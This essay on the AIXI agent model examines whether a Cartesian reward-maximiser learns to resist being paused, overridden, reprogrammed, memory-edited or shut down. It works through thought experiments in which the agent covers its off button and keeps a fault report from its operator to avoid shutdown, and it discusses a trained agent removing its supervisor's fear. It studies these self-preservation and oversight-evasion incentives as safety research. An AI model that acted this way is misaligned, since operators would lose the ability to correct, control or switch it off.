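# Cartesian agents such as AIXI, and whether they learn to resist being switched off

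## AIXI and what it can represent about itself

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience what kind of world it is in, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in a 2005 book. No computer can evaluate the equation that defines AIXI, so researchers use it as an idealisation, proving theorems about it to find out how a very capable reward-maximiser would behave in general. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a combination of sequential decision theory, which specifies how to act when the probabilities that govern the world are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which specifies how to predict a sequence when they are unknown.

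The equation treats the agent and the world as separate, connected only by the actions the agent sends out and the percepts it receives. The literature calls such an agent Cartesian, or dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. A real machine is an embedded agent. Its processor, memory and program are part of the world, where an operator (a person who can switch the agent off, override it, reward it or alter it) can access them.

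The definition of AIXI doesn't imply that a Cartesian agent would be indifferent to what happens to the computer it runs on, even if the agent has no notion that it runs on one. It might still come to guard its power switch, resist an override, or tamper with its own inputs. Explaining why requires going through the definition in some detail.

### The definition

The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the same arrangement, with the environment as a machine that reads the agent's actions from its input tape and writes observations and rewards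 on its output tape.

An environment is also a rule. Given a sequence of actions, it assigns probabilities to sequences of percepts, on the condition that no percept depends on actions still to come. These probabilities need not add up to one, so the theory works with semimeasures. A semimeasure is a function $\nu$ from finite strings to numbers between 0 and 1 such that

$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(x) \ge \sum_{y} \nu(xy) \ \text{ for every string } x,$$

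where $\epsilon$ is the empty string and $xy$ is the string $x$ followed by the symbol $y$. An ordinary probability measure has equality in both places. Suppose that after some string a semimeasure gives 0.5 to a zero and 0.4 to a one. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that nothing further comes. The theory has to tolerate this gap because some programs compute forever without printing another symbol, and the halting problem rules out any general procedure for weeding them out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed reading the gap as the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies.

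AIXI's hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every environment that is lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. Every computable environment is in there. Before any experience, each environment $\nu$ has the weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. One extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of all the environments is the universal mixture $\xi$, which serves as AIXI's prediction of the next percept:

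$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

The weights $w_\nu(h_{<t})$ in this sum are posterior weights. By Bayes' rule, each is the prior weight of $\nu$ multiplied by the probability that $\nu$ assigned to the percepts received so far, given the actions taken, and divided by the probability that the whole mixture assigned to those percepts.

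A toy case with two environments shows how AIXI learns from experience and chooses actions. AIXI steers a robot that carries loads across a room, and the shortest path brushes against a grey cabinet. A load delivered by the short path earns 1 and a dropped load earns 0, while a detour always earns 0.6. In the simpler environment, with a complexity of 3 bits, the cabinet is ordinary furniture, and the robot drops one load in ten on the short path. In the other, with a complexity of 5 bits, brushing the cabinet somehow makes the robot drop nine loads in ten. Realistic environments would need far more bits, but only the difference in bits affects the ratio of the prior weights. Here the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the short path has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which is more than the detour's 0.6. AIXI takes the short path, and the robot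 brushes the cabinet and drops its load. The weights become $\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{1}{10}$ and $\frac{1}{32}\times\frac{9}{10}$, a ratio of 4 to 9. The short path is now worth about 0.35, so AIXI picks the detour for the next trip.

The real agent does this over all of $\mathcal{M}$ and looks ahead to the end of its life. For a life of $m$ steps, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole agent in one line. In the notation used here, with $a_{1:m}$ short for the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and $e_{1:m}$ for the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

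$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The last sum goes over every program $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when $U$ runs it on the actions $a_{1:m}$. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and shorter programs get more weight. The agent learns because a program that gets any past percept wrong drops out of this sum. The large bracket adds up the rewards from the current step $t$ to the last step $m$. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step, and each $\max$ takes the best action at a later step, given the percepts received by then. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action to take now. This version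 weights programs by their length, whereas the mixture weights environments by their complexity. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives both constructions, which agree up to a constant factor. Versions without a last step multiply each reward by a discount $\gamma_t$, where the discounts have a finite sum.

AIXI is often described as the most intelligent agent possible, a claim with an exact and rather narrow meaning. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence is that same average, so AIXI scores highest by definition. An average over environments guarantees little about any single one, and the environment of interest here is unusual because it contains the agent's own off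 switch.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Every hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ takes the agent's actions as given. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes a computable environment as something that receives an action from the agent and outputs a perception. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. It assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to the actions themselves. So no hypothesis in the class describes where the actions come from, and no observation can count for or against such a description.

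In AIXI's one-line formula, every action from the current step to the last is the result of a $\max$. The formula does not sum over the ways a damaged or reprogrammed computer might choose something else. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. They compare it to a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same comparison with a player named Alexei, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can treat himself as an indivisible atom that never changes. His counterpart Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, so she can't treat herself this way.

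Another obstacle is that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in $\mathcal{M}$. Leike and Hutter place AIXI on the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks uncomputable problems by difficulty. The environments are at the lowest uncomputable level, where a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI as usually defined, with an infinite future, is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. (In 2012 Hutter had still described the finite-lifetime version as limit computable.) Leike and Hutter give two reasons. One is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting a tie is harder than estimating a value. The other is that the standard formula for the value of an infinite future conditions on the agent's surviving forever. If one accepts actions within some small $\varepsilon$ of the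 best and defines value recursively, the result is limit computable.

Even this relaxed agent is too hard to compute for its own hypotheses to represent it. Leike and Hutter prove that, at least for some choices of the universal machine, finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is undecidable. They also prove that if a program can enumerate a policy, a program can decide it, because the agent has only finitely many actions to rule out. An environment could contain a near-optimal AIXI and display its moves on a screen. If that environment were lower semicomputable, a program could enumerate the moves and therefore decide them, contradicting the first result. So the environment is not in $\mathcal{M}$.

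These obstacles are independent, and removing one leaves the other standing. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that predicts actions and percepts together as a single sequence, so that actions stop being outside inputs, and this variant is still harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. In the other direction, Hutter's survey describes a computable approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. It is an ordinary program, of the same stuff as its games, and it treats its actions as inputs all the same. (Reflective oracles, a device for enlarging the hypothesis class, close the gap in computability by another route.)

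Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents typically function well only when the true environment is among their hypotheses, and that for AIXI this is a weak assumption because its hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ is so large. The assumption fails when the world contains AIXI's own computer. The guarantee of good performance then no longer applies, but we can't predict from that alone how the agent will behave. Wyeth and Hutter similarly complain that people have usually assumed, without proof, that the variant that predicts its own actions fails.

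Making the agent computable doesn't give it full self-knowledge either. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each one $t$ steps of computation per cycle. Running them all takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, so no single program can replay AIXItl's whole calculation in its $t$ steps. A program can contain its own source code without paradox, but it can't run that code to the end in fewer steps than the code needs. A shortcut to the same outputs might exist in special cases, so the limitation holds in general but may have exceptions.

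$\mathcal{M}$ can contain an approximate self-model, such as a simulation of a robot with its camera, motors and warm processor, in which a stand-in that takes little compute replaces the processor's actual calculation. The prior gives this hypothesis less weight for every bit needed to describe the stand-in. Predicting the agent's actions does not recover that weight, because every rival hypothesis receives those actions as inputs. The self-model can gain weight over its rivals only by better predicting percepts that depend on the machine's inner workings, such as readings from a thermometer on the casing or remarks by engineers who have read the logs. When AIXI plans, the maximizations in its planning formula still determine its future actions, whatever the stand-in would have done. Hutter asked whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and exploiting a model of itself,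 including aspects of its own algorithm, and left the question open. By the reasoning above, AIXI could have some of such a model, but its planning would not use the part that predicts its own choices.

### Three claims that do not stand or fall together

Strictly, no machine in a computable universe runs AIXI. Talk of "AIXI's computer" refers to a very close approximation, or to an imagined world whose physics allows more than ours does. With that understood, discussions of AIXI and its computer tend to slide between three claims:

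- AIXI cannot represent the thought "I run on that machine".
- AIXI cannot learn that events at that machine affect its rewards.
- AIXI will not act to protect that machine.

The two obstacles above show that the claim about representation is correct. The agent may have a detailed hypothesis about a nearby computer that behaves very much like AIXI, but no hypothesis makes that computer the source of the actions the agent is about to choose.

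The claim about learning is much stronger, and the robot with the grey cabinet is a counterexample to it. Suppose the cabinet houses the computer that runs the agent, and a knock stalls the processor for a second, so the robot freezes in mid-turn and the load slides off. The earlier calculation still applies unchanged. An environment in which brushing the cabinet leads to dropped loads is computable, and it gains weight from the evidence like any other. More generally, $\mathcal{M}$ contains an environment for every computable way the state of a piece of hardware could affect later percepts, including environments where actions stop having any effect once a certain wire is cut. AIXI can find such a pattern without a concept of itself, just as a player can learn that the screen goes dark whenever someone trips over a certain cable without knowing what a console is.

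AIXI needs evidence to learn what an event does. It could learn from the knock because the knock changed its percepts and it was still running afterwards to receive them. It cannot learn from an event that has no effect on later percepts. If an event permanently stops the agent the first time it happens, AIXI can learn about the danger in time only from milder accidents. This is the root of the "anvil problem", the worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. So there are surely some events at the machine whose effects AIXI cannot learn, but this depends on the event and isn't settled by the agent's inability to refer to itself.

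The robot already protects the cabinet by taking the detour, for a reward of 0.6 instead of a possible 1. This is an incentive to resist an intervention, meaning that the policy that is best by the agent's own beliefs and utility prevents the intervention, even if that gives up some reward. Had the knocks raised its rewards, the same agent would have sought them out, so knowing their effects is not enough to make an agent protect its machine. An agent can also protect its machine without knowing what the machine does. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts. Its reason to look after the battery would be just as strong if the battery powered nothing. He lists as an open question whether self-preservation can be learned or must be partly innate.

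### Where each intervention falls

The case of the cabinet suggests classifying each thing an operator might do by whether it happens inside or outside the agent's boundary. The inside contains only the policy and the stored history that the policy takes as input. Actions and percepts cross the boundary. Everything else is part of the environment, and AIXI can form hypotheses about it.

- A pause stops the agent, which later resumes. The stop is on the agent's side, and no cycle takes place while it lasts. Its consequences are on the environment's side, because the world has moved on by the time the next percept arrives.
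- A shutdown stops the agent for good. It too is on the agent's side, and there is no next percept in which a loss could show up. A hypothesis can express it through the missing probability of a semimeasure, or as a state in which the same percept repeats forever.
- An override leaves the agent running and replaces its actions. If the replacement happens after the action has left the agent, it is on the environment's side: a hypothesis can take in one action and respond as though to another. If the operator also rewrites the action in the agent's own record, the override reaches across to the agent's side.
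- A change of program swaps the policy for a different one. This lies wholly on the agent's side, and the formula has no variable for it.
- A change of memory edits the stored history, again on the agent's side. The Bayesian update treats whatever history it finds as what happened.
- A change of inputs rewrites percepts before the agent receives them. It is on the environment's side, at the incoming channel, and to AIXI the rewritten percept is simply the percept.

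## What such an agent learns to guard: power, program and memory

Stuart Armstrong, working with Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans, tried several of these interventions on an AIXI-like agent in a thought experiment. The agent's utility is the number of certain objects, which Armstrong calls Grues, that exist at each time step, added up over time with some cutoff or discount. When the first bit of its output is 1, a new Grue appears, and when it is 0, an existing one disappears. The agent observes the time and the number of Grues, and it has run for long enough to work out these rules. The operators also have a button that, depending on the version of the experiment, switches the agent off for one step, reverses its program, erases its memory or alters it.

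He concluded that the agent would probably guard its power supply, and would guard its memory against harmful alterations, but would let people change its program or wipe its memory completely. The agent has no instinct for self-preservation, and it cares about a button only if its own record indicates that pressing it makes the future worse.

### A pause as a jump in the clock

Suppose the agent has 13 objects at tick 42 and outputs a 1. Normally it would have 14 at tick 43 and, after another 1, 15 at tick 44. Instead, an operator presses the button. The agent is off during tick 43, two untended objects decay, and the next percept shows tick 44 and 12 objects. Because the clock has advanced by two, the agent can rule out programs in which it always advances by one. Programs in which a press makes the clock skip a tick and some objects vanish remain consistent with what the agent has seen.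 Since the agent saw the button go down, it can connect the press with the skipped tick and the lost objects.

The press left the agent three objects short. Two decayed, and it would have made the third during the missing tick. Suppose the agent now plans ten ticks ahead, makes one object per tick and, for simplicity, cares only about how many of these objects exist at the end. It expects one press in that time, which it can prevent by fitting a cover over the button, but doing so leaves it with one fewer object. It expects to finish with $10 - 3 = 7$ objects if it leaves the button uncovered and $10 - 1 = 9$ if it covers it, so it fits the cover.

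This result depends on what happens during the pause and on how the agent counts time. An agent that counts only the steps it observes still gets its ten steps of work after a pause, because the missing tick was never one of its steps. A press then costs it only the two objects that decay. The possible combinations give these totals:

| | Objects decay during a pause | Objects do not decay |
|---|---|---|
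| Deadline after ten ticks of the world's clock | uncovered 7, covered 9 | uncovered 9, covered 9 |
| Deadline after ten steps that the agent observes | uncovered 8, covered 9 | uncovered 10, covered 9 |

Removing the decay while keeping the world's clock leaves the agent indifferent, since it loses exactly as much by covering the button as by missing the tick. If there is no decay and the agent counts only observed steps, it loses nothing when the button is pressed. It then has no incentive to resist, and it leaves the button alone because a cover would waste an object.

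In general, let $N$ be the number of presses the agent expects over its planning period, $L$ the utility it expects to lose with each press, and $c$ the cost of reliably preventing them. The agent blocks the button when

$$N \times L > c.$$

In the first version of the example this is $1 \times 3 > 1$. All three quantities come from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with no evidence about presses, or about anything resembling them, may badly misjudge $L$. The loss can also be negative. If the operators used each pause to add objects to the stock, the agent would have a reason to get its button pressed as often as possible.

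Armstrong expected the agent to generalise. Its model of how the button makes the clock jump might be complicated enough to include the wiring, and if it experienced power surges, or knocks that made it stutter, it would have more things to avoid. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents which include their own vulnerability in their calculations will choose unintended actions to protect themselves. Armstrong's agent behaves the same way without including its vulnerability. All of this assumes that the agent comes back on after being switched off.

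One reader of Armstrong's argument objected that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, cannot have Grues as its goal, only the numbers on its reward channel. The objection is correct. In a revised example, a sensor counts the objects and sends a reward at each step equal to the change in the count since the last percept. Making an object earns 1, so ten steps without a press earn 10. If a press causes a pause in which two objects decay, the agent then receives $-1$ where it would have received $+1$, and the total is 8. If the cover again reduces the total by 1, the agent earns 9 with it and therefore fits it. The agent only needs to predict that a press takes 2 off its reward. Without the decay, it would earn 10 by leaving the button alone.

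The objection does settle how AIXI counts time. Its formula adds up rewards cycle by cycle, so AIXI belongs in the lower row of the table, and a pause that leaves the world exactly as it was loses it no reward. In a follow-up, *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Armstrong suggested that AIXI would probably dislike being off for an hour because it loses an hour of influence over the universe. Under AIXI's formula, the lost hour matters only if opportunities for reward expire while it is off, as they would if the operators rewarded a job only when it was finished by noon. Opportunities do expire like this in most realistic settings, so his conclusion is probably right in practice. The same reader also complained that AIXI would take over the reward channel if it could, which is a separate danger from resisting the button.

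### A button that reverses the program

Suppose that pressing the button flips the agent's utility function or reverses its decision procedure. Armstrong treats the two as equivalent, since either way the agent outputs a 0 where it would have output a 1. If someone presses the button halfway through the ten steps, the agent makes five objects, destroys five and finishes with none. Beforehand, though, it expects to finish with ten whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even one object to cover it.

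This is because, after a press, every 1 in the record still precedes a rise in the count, and every 0 precedes a fall. A hypothesis in which the output alone determines the count has therefore predicted every percept correctly, before and after the press. The agent doesn't need to explain why it started to output zeros, because its hypotheses take its past actions as inputs, and the percepts are unsurprising given those actions.

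The record also fits a rival hypothesis, that the count falls after a press whatever the agent does. The agent never output a 1 after the press, so it never ran the test that would have refuted this. But the rival takes more bits to describe. If it needs 20 extra bits, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the simpler hypothesis. Both hypotheses predicted the same percepts, so the press doesn't change that ratio. Even if the rival implies a loss of ten objects, the expected loss is around 0.00001 of an object, far less than the agent would have to give up for the cover. Armstrong wrote that, as far as the agent can tell, the button has no effect whatsoever. More exactly, the press gives the agent no evidence about the button, and the agent favors the hypothesis that the button has no effect because that hypothesis is simpler.

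After the reversal, the agent destroys objects and still believes just as firmly that another press would change nothing, so it won't stop the operators from changing it back.

Better sensors don't fix this problem. In Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, an invented defender of AIXI named Xia proposes attaching a scanner that feeds the states of the agent's transistors into its observations, so that it can learn how its body relates to its computation. Bensinger replies that the agent could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories, because the AIXI equation assumes this. In the discussion under Nate Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, one participant said that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its RAM correlate with its inductions, but still wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic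 ray from corrupting the code that performs them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists requirements for a theory of embedded agents but still explicitly leaves out policies that the environment can modify.

An agent that doesn't resist correction is convenient for operators who want to fix a faulty program. But the agent is just as indifferent to a burglar at the keyboard, or to its own robot arm swinging towards the circuit board. Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may tend towards highly risky behaviour if it doesn't recognise that outside forces might alter its computing device or memory.

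The indifference also depends on how people behave around the button. Armstrong notes that the agent could acquire indirect preferences about the button because its operators may act differently when it is down. If they lock up the agent's materials after every press, the agent will learn from the record that presses precede a shortage. The loss $L$ is then positive, and the agent has the same reason to guard this button as it had to guard the power switch, even though it still doesn't know what the button does to its program.

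### Could it notice that its own behaviour changes?

Several readers found the second case hard to accept, because a very intelligent agent ought to notice that it makes objects when the button is up and destroys them when it is down. One suggested that the agent would hypothesise that some nearby entity tries to maximise or minimise the number of objects, depending on the button's position. An agent that wanted more objects would then protect the button's current position, without understanding that it was itself that entity.

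Armstrong replied that the agent already knows the count fell because it chose to output the bit that destroys objects. His reply holds for AIXI as defined, because a hypothesis gains no weight for correctly predicting the agent's actions. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* adopts the same rule for a different kind of universal agent. That agent's actions are treated as choices rather than evidence, so its beliefs change only through the world's responses.

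The objection is harder to dismiss if the agent can see, as in a mirror, the robot arm that makes and destroys the objects, because its percepts then include its own behaviour. A hypothesis in which the button governs the arm might then gain weight by predicting what the arm does. But that hypothesis needs extra bits to compute the arm's movements, while a hypothesis in which the arm follows the agent's output receives those movements as an input. The agent therefore favours the second, simpler hypothesis as long as the arm's movements match its output. They stop matching when someone overrides an action after it has left the agent, but not when someone changes the agent's program.

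The readers' intuition better fits the variant of AIXI that predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, which Wyeth and Hutter call "joint AIXI". This agent can notice the correlation between the button and its actions, because a hypothesis gains weight by predicting those actions. Suppose the agent outputs ten 1s before the button is pressed and ten 0s after. A hypothesis in which the button determines the output predicts all 20 actions with certainty, while one that treats each action as a coin flip gives the whole series a probability of $2^{-20}$. The button hypothesis therefore gains a factor of about a million, which offsets 20 extra bits of description.

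Even so, joint AIXI may not do anything about it. It still plans by choosing the best action at each later step. When it considers outputting a 1 after some future press, it conditions its forecast on that 1. The button hypothesis ruled out that output, so the hypothesis drops out of the forecast, and the remaining ones predict a new object as usual. The agent can believe that zeros have always followed a press and still plan to output ones. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the decision rule is arguably short-sighted, because the agent's forecast ignores the decisions it intends to make later. To guard the button for the reason the readers had in mind, an agent would have to predict its own later choices and use those predictions when planning.

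### The people who press the button

The agent can still model its operators. They are outside its boundary, their actions reach it as percepts, and if human brains are computable then $\mathcal{M}$ contains accurate models of them. Bensinger grants Xia that AIXI can make any accurate prediction about human brains that a human can, but he says it lacks the further thought that it resembles those brains. A person who sees a stranger take a drug and start to hallucinate can conclude something about taking the drug themselves. An AIXI that watches technicians reverse the program of a robot just like its own learns about that robot but draws no conclusion about itself. Operators could make themselves somewhat harder to predict by letting a second AIXI decide when to press the button. The first AIXI would then have to rely on an approximation of the second, because AIXI cannot consider other uncomputable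 AIXI agents in its environment, as *From AGI to ASI* points out.

With enough data, an agent facing ordinary human operators can learn which states of the operator come before a press and act on those states before anyone reaches for the button. Suppose an operator who reads a fault report switches the agent off nine times out of ten, and one who hasn't read a report does so one time in ten. A report is on its way. The agent loses three objects if the button is pressed, one if it covers the button, and half an object if it diverts the report. If it does nothing, it expects to lose 2.7 objects. If it covers the button, it loses 1, and if it diverts the report, it expects to lose $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. So the agent keeps the report from the operator and leaves the button uncovered.

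In this example the agent's ignorance about itself gives the operators very little protection, because everything the agent needs to model (the operator, the button and the consequences of a press) is in the environment. If the button instead reversed the agent's program, the agent could model the operator just as well, but it would see no loss to prevent and would let the report through.

### Erased memory

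Armstrong claims that the agent will never act to protect its memory from erasure as such, because each erasure removes the evidence that anything bad happened. After a complete erasure, the history is empty and every hypothesis is back at its prior weight. He allows that the agent may learn to prevent attempts at erasure if they sometimes fail and leave behind a harmful alteration.

Telling the agent about the erasures wouldn't help much either. The operators could pin up a note listing the date of every wipe, and the agent could learn to predict such notes. But AIXI plans as though it will always act on its full history, so it never considers a future in which it has forgotten something and acts worse as a result.

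Partial erasure is more useful to an operator than complete erasure. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose stored history the environment can rewrite. They prove that an environment can keep truncating an agent's memory, at a rate proportional to time, while the agent's record always looks genuine to it. For example, the environment lets the agent run for ten steps, deletes the last five from its record, changes the final observation of what is left, and repeats. After 1,000 steps the agent remembers 500, and the environment has tampered with its memory 100 times. Every action in the record is one the agent would have taken, so even an agent that checked its record for foreign actions would find none. Orseau and Ring add that the environment may get more information out of the agent than the agent can detect. An interrogator could ask it a question,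 rewind it, and try a different question.

With a visible clock, like the one in Armstrong's set-up, an agent can learn a false lesson from a partial erasure. If someone deletes everything after tick 45 and the next percept shows tick 51, the gap in the record looks exactly like a pause. But the agent was working during the forgotten ticks, so six new objects seem to have appeared all at once. An agent that reasons as Armstrong describes would take this for a lucky event and try to bring it about again.

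Orseau and Ring also describe an environment in which an agent cannot learn from failure, because each failure resets its memory to the same state. The environment records the agent's second action and from then on gives a reward only when the agent takes a different one. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never gets the reward. An agent that chooses at random between two actions gets it about half the time. AIXI is deterministic, which is no disadvantage in the usual setting, where the environment cannot alter its memory.

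### Altered memory

In the last case, a press changes some of the agent's memories. The agent remembers making no object at a certain step, yet the next percept shows one more object than before. Because it treats its memories as accurate, it concludes that the world did something very strange. It will then look for the cause, so that it can repeat the event if it was good or prevent it if it was bad.

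The difficulty is that the press comes after the event it seems to explain. Suppose a press at step 100 alters the record of step 10. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the agent cannot learn that the press caused the change. What happens at step 100 generally depends on actions the agent took after step 10, and none of its hypotheses lets a percept depend on later actions. The same reader asked why the agent should notice anything. If the operators make the edit properly, the agent believes that the world has always been as its record describes.

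Armstrong answered that he meant imperfect edits, such as a count that runs 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 in a world where no known process makes two objects at once. He addressed the timing problem by relying on the agent's model of the operators. If they already planned at step 10 to press the button at step 100, their plan comes before both the oddity and the press. An agent that modelled people well enough could learn that a certain frame of mind in the operators correlates with oddities in the world. It would then try to get them into that frame of mind, or keep them out of it.

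This works only if the edit leaves an inconsistency, the operators form the plan before the moment whose record they later change, and signs of the plan appear in the agent's percepts. If the operators decide at step 95 to alter step 10, the record of step 10 contains no sign of the plan. Another reader asked whether an AIXI could protect itself in a box where it couldn't see any humans. On this account it couldn't, at least not from altered memories. What the agent learns is also unstable. Until the operators press the button, the record of step 10 is accurate and shows that their mood made no difference to the count. Only the edit supplies evidence of a connection. The agent therefore learns the rule after each press, and the next time the operators are in that mood, it sees the rule fail until they press again.

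Orseau and Ring found one check that an agent could make for skilful edits to its record. If the record contains an action that the agent would not have chosen, the record is provably false, so the agent could catch careless edits by recomputing its past actions. They then consider an environment that keeps the record at the right length, so that even a reliable watch would not reveal the edits, and argue that it can deceive a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI infinitely often. In some environments, such an agent eventually stops exploring and settles into a computable routine. From then on, the environment can calculate which actions a false record must contain to pass the check. Encryption would not solve the problem in general, because the agent could encrypt its memory only in environments that let it write to that memory.

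Orseau and Ring argue that an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward should do better. No environment can consistently predict such an agent's actions, they argue, so none can forge its record more than finitely many times without leaving traces. They concede that this is not a full proof and that a systematic relabelling of the record might still go undetected. For AIXI, Armstrong's claim that it would protect itself from bad memories is much less secure than his claim about the power button, because it depends on clumsy operators who plan ahead and reveal their plans.

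### Training the agent to behave as if it knew

In a follow-up, Armstrong considers how much of this a teacher could change. He puts a human in charge of AIXI's reward channel, and the human lowers the reward whenever something dangerous approaches the computer. After enough different dangers, the agent should produce plans that look a lot like self-defence. The human could also reward the agent for leaving intact a robot that repairs it after mild damage, or for building copies of that robot. The agent would then come to value its own repair without any model of itself. For tasks that an agent can win only by restricting its own computation, the human could train it to hand the work to simpler subagents, or to press a button that happens to cut its calculations short.

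The same method would work on the button that reverses the program. Pressing that button has no effect in the agent's record, but a human can create one by lowering the reward each time someone reaches for it. So the indifference described above applies to an agent that nobody has trained on that button, whether on purpose or by accident. Armstrong concluded that categorical statements about how AIXI would or wouldn't behave are wrong. He claimed only that there was a chance the method could work, and said it might require a human of unfeasibly large intelligence.

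One reader replied that the agent might instead learn a similar rule, that it is bad when the human senses danger. Because people notice some dangers and miss others, this rule would predict the rewards better than the intended one. The agent could then satisfy the rule by removing the human's fear, and go on to experiment with nuclear weapons. Armstrong called this a very valid point.

Bensinger develops the same worry against Xia, who wants to train AIXI with small, safe injuries. If AIXI sees its right arm slow down when a magnet is held to one of its fuses, Xia argues, it will gradually acquire a correct model of its own hardware. Xia adds that nothing generalises better than Solomonoff induction, so after eight deadly things that hurt as they come near, the agent will predict the ninth. Bensinger answers that it will predict what its programmers think is deadly. If a threat is exotic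 enough, the agent may expect them not to notice it or lower the reward, and so it won't care. Small punishments on the way to a cliff edge also leave open the hypothesis that a large reward lies at the bottom. To outweigh that, the agent would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still collect, which is roughly 1,000 for an agent with 1,000 steps left and at most 1 per step. AIXI will also notice that the teacher's hands move towards the punishment button just before each punishment. It will suspect that without the hands there would be no punishment and, given an unsupervised moment near the cliff, it will find that none comes.

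The last of these replies seems the hardest to answer, because it follows from the agent's learning well. The lesson was about the teacher, whom the agent models better the longer the training lasts. But Xia's side of the argument has some merit. Where the danger itself produces the warning, as when a knock stalls the processor and the robot drops its load, the agent can test the lesson with nobody watching and will find that it still holds.

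Another reader of the follow-up suggested skipping the training. Training such an agent amounts to starting its memory with a carefully chosen string $s_0$, after which it assigns any continuation $s$ the probability $P(s_0 s \mid s_0)$ instead of $P(s)$. This changes the prior indirectly. The reader argued that someone who knows which prior they want could write it in directly, and that this approach, taken far enough, would produce a machine that works on completely different principles from AIXI.

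## Permanent shutdown and the end of percepts

Unlike a pause, a permanent shutdown leaves no trace in AIXI's history, so that history consists entirely of steps the agent survived. Even if AIXI has observed operators scrapping a hundred machines of its own model, its history will never include its own permanent shutdown.

The agent's expectations about permanent shutdown must therefore come from its prior or from extrapolating from other events. These expectations can still be quite definite, and Martin and colleagues worked them out for AIXI and for a simpler agent that knows the true environment from the start.

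### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues call the missing probability of a semimeasure $\nu$ its measure loss:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death at step $t$ as the event that the environment returns no percept. The probability of dying at that step is therefore $L_\nu$, the amount by which $\nu$'s probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1. Without a new percept the policy has no input, and the agent never acts again. The definition is very general, because for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly that loss at each step.

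Death can also be modelled as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. Theorem 5 shows that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided that the reward in that state is 0. The proof adds a new percept $e^d$, with a reward of 0, to an environment $\mu$. In the resulting environment $\mu'$, every ordinary percept keeps its old probability, and $e^d$ receives the missing probability, so that the total is one. Once $e^d$ has occurred, it repeats forever. The value of a policy in $\mu'$ is the sum of the same terms as in $\mu$, plus terms for $e^d$, which are all 0 because its reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$.

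The agent therefore doesn't need a concept of death to take death into account. It behaves as though it would receive a reward of 0 at every step after death, even though nobody chose that value or wrote it into the agent's program.

### How the reward range changes the agent's attitude

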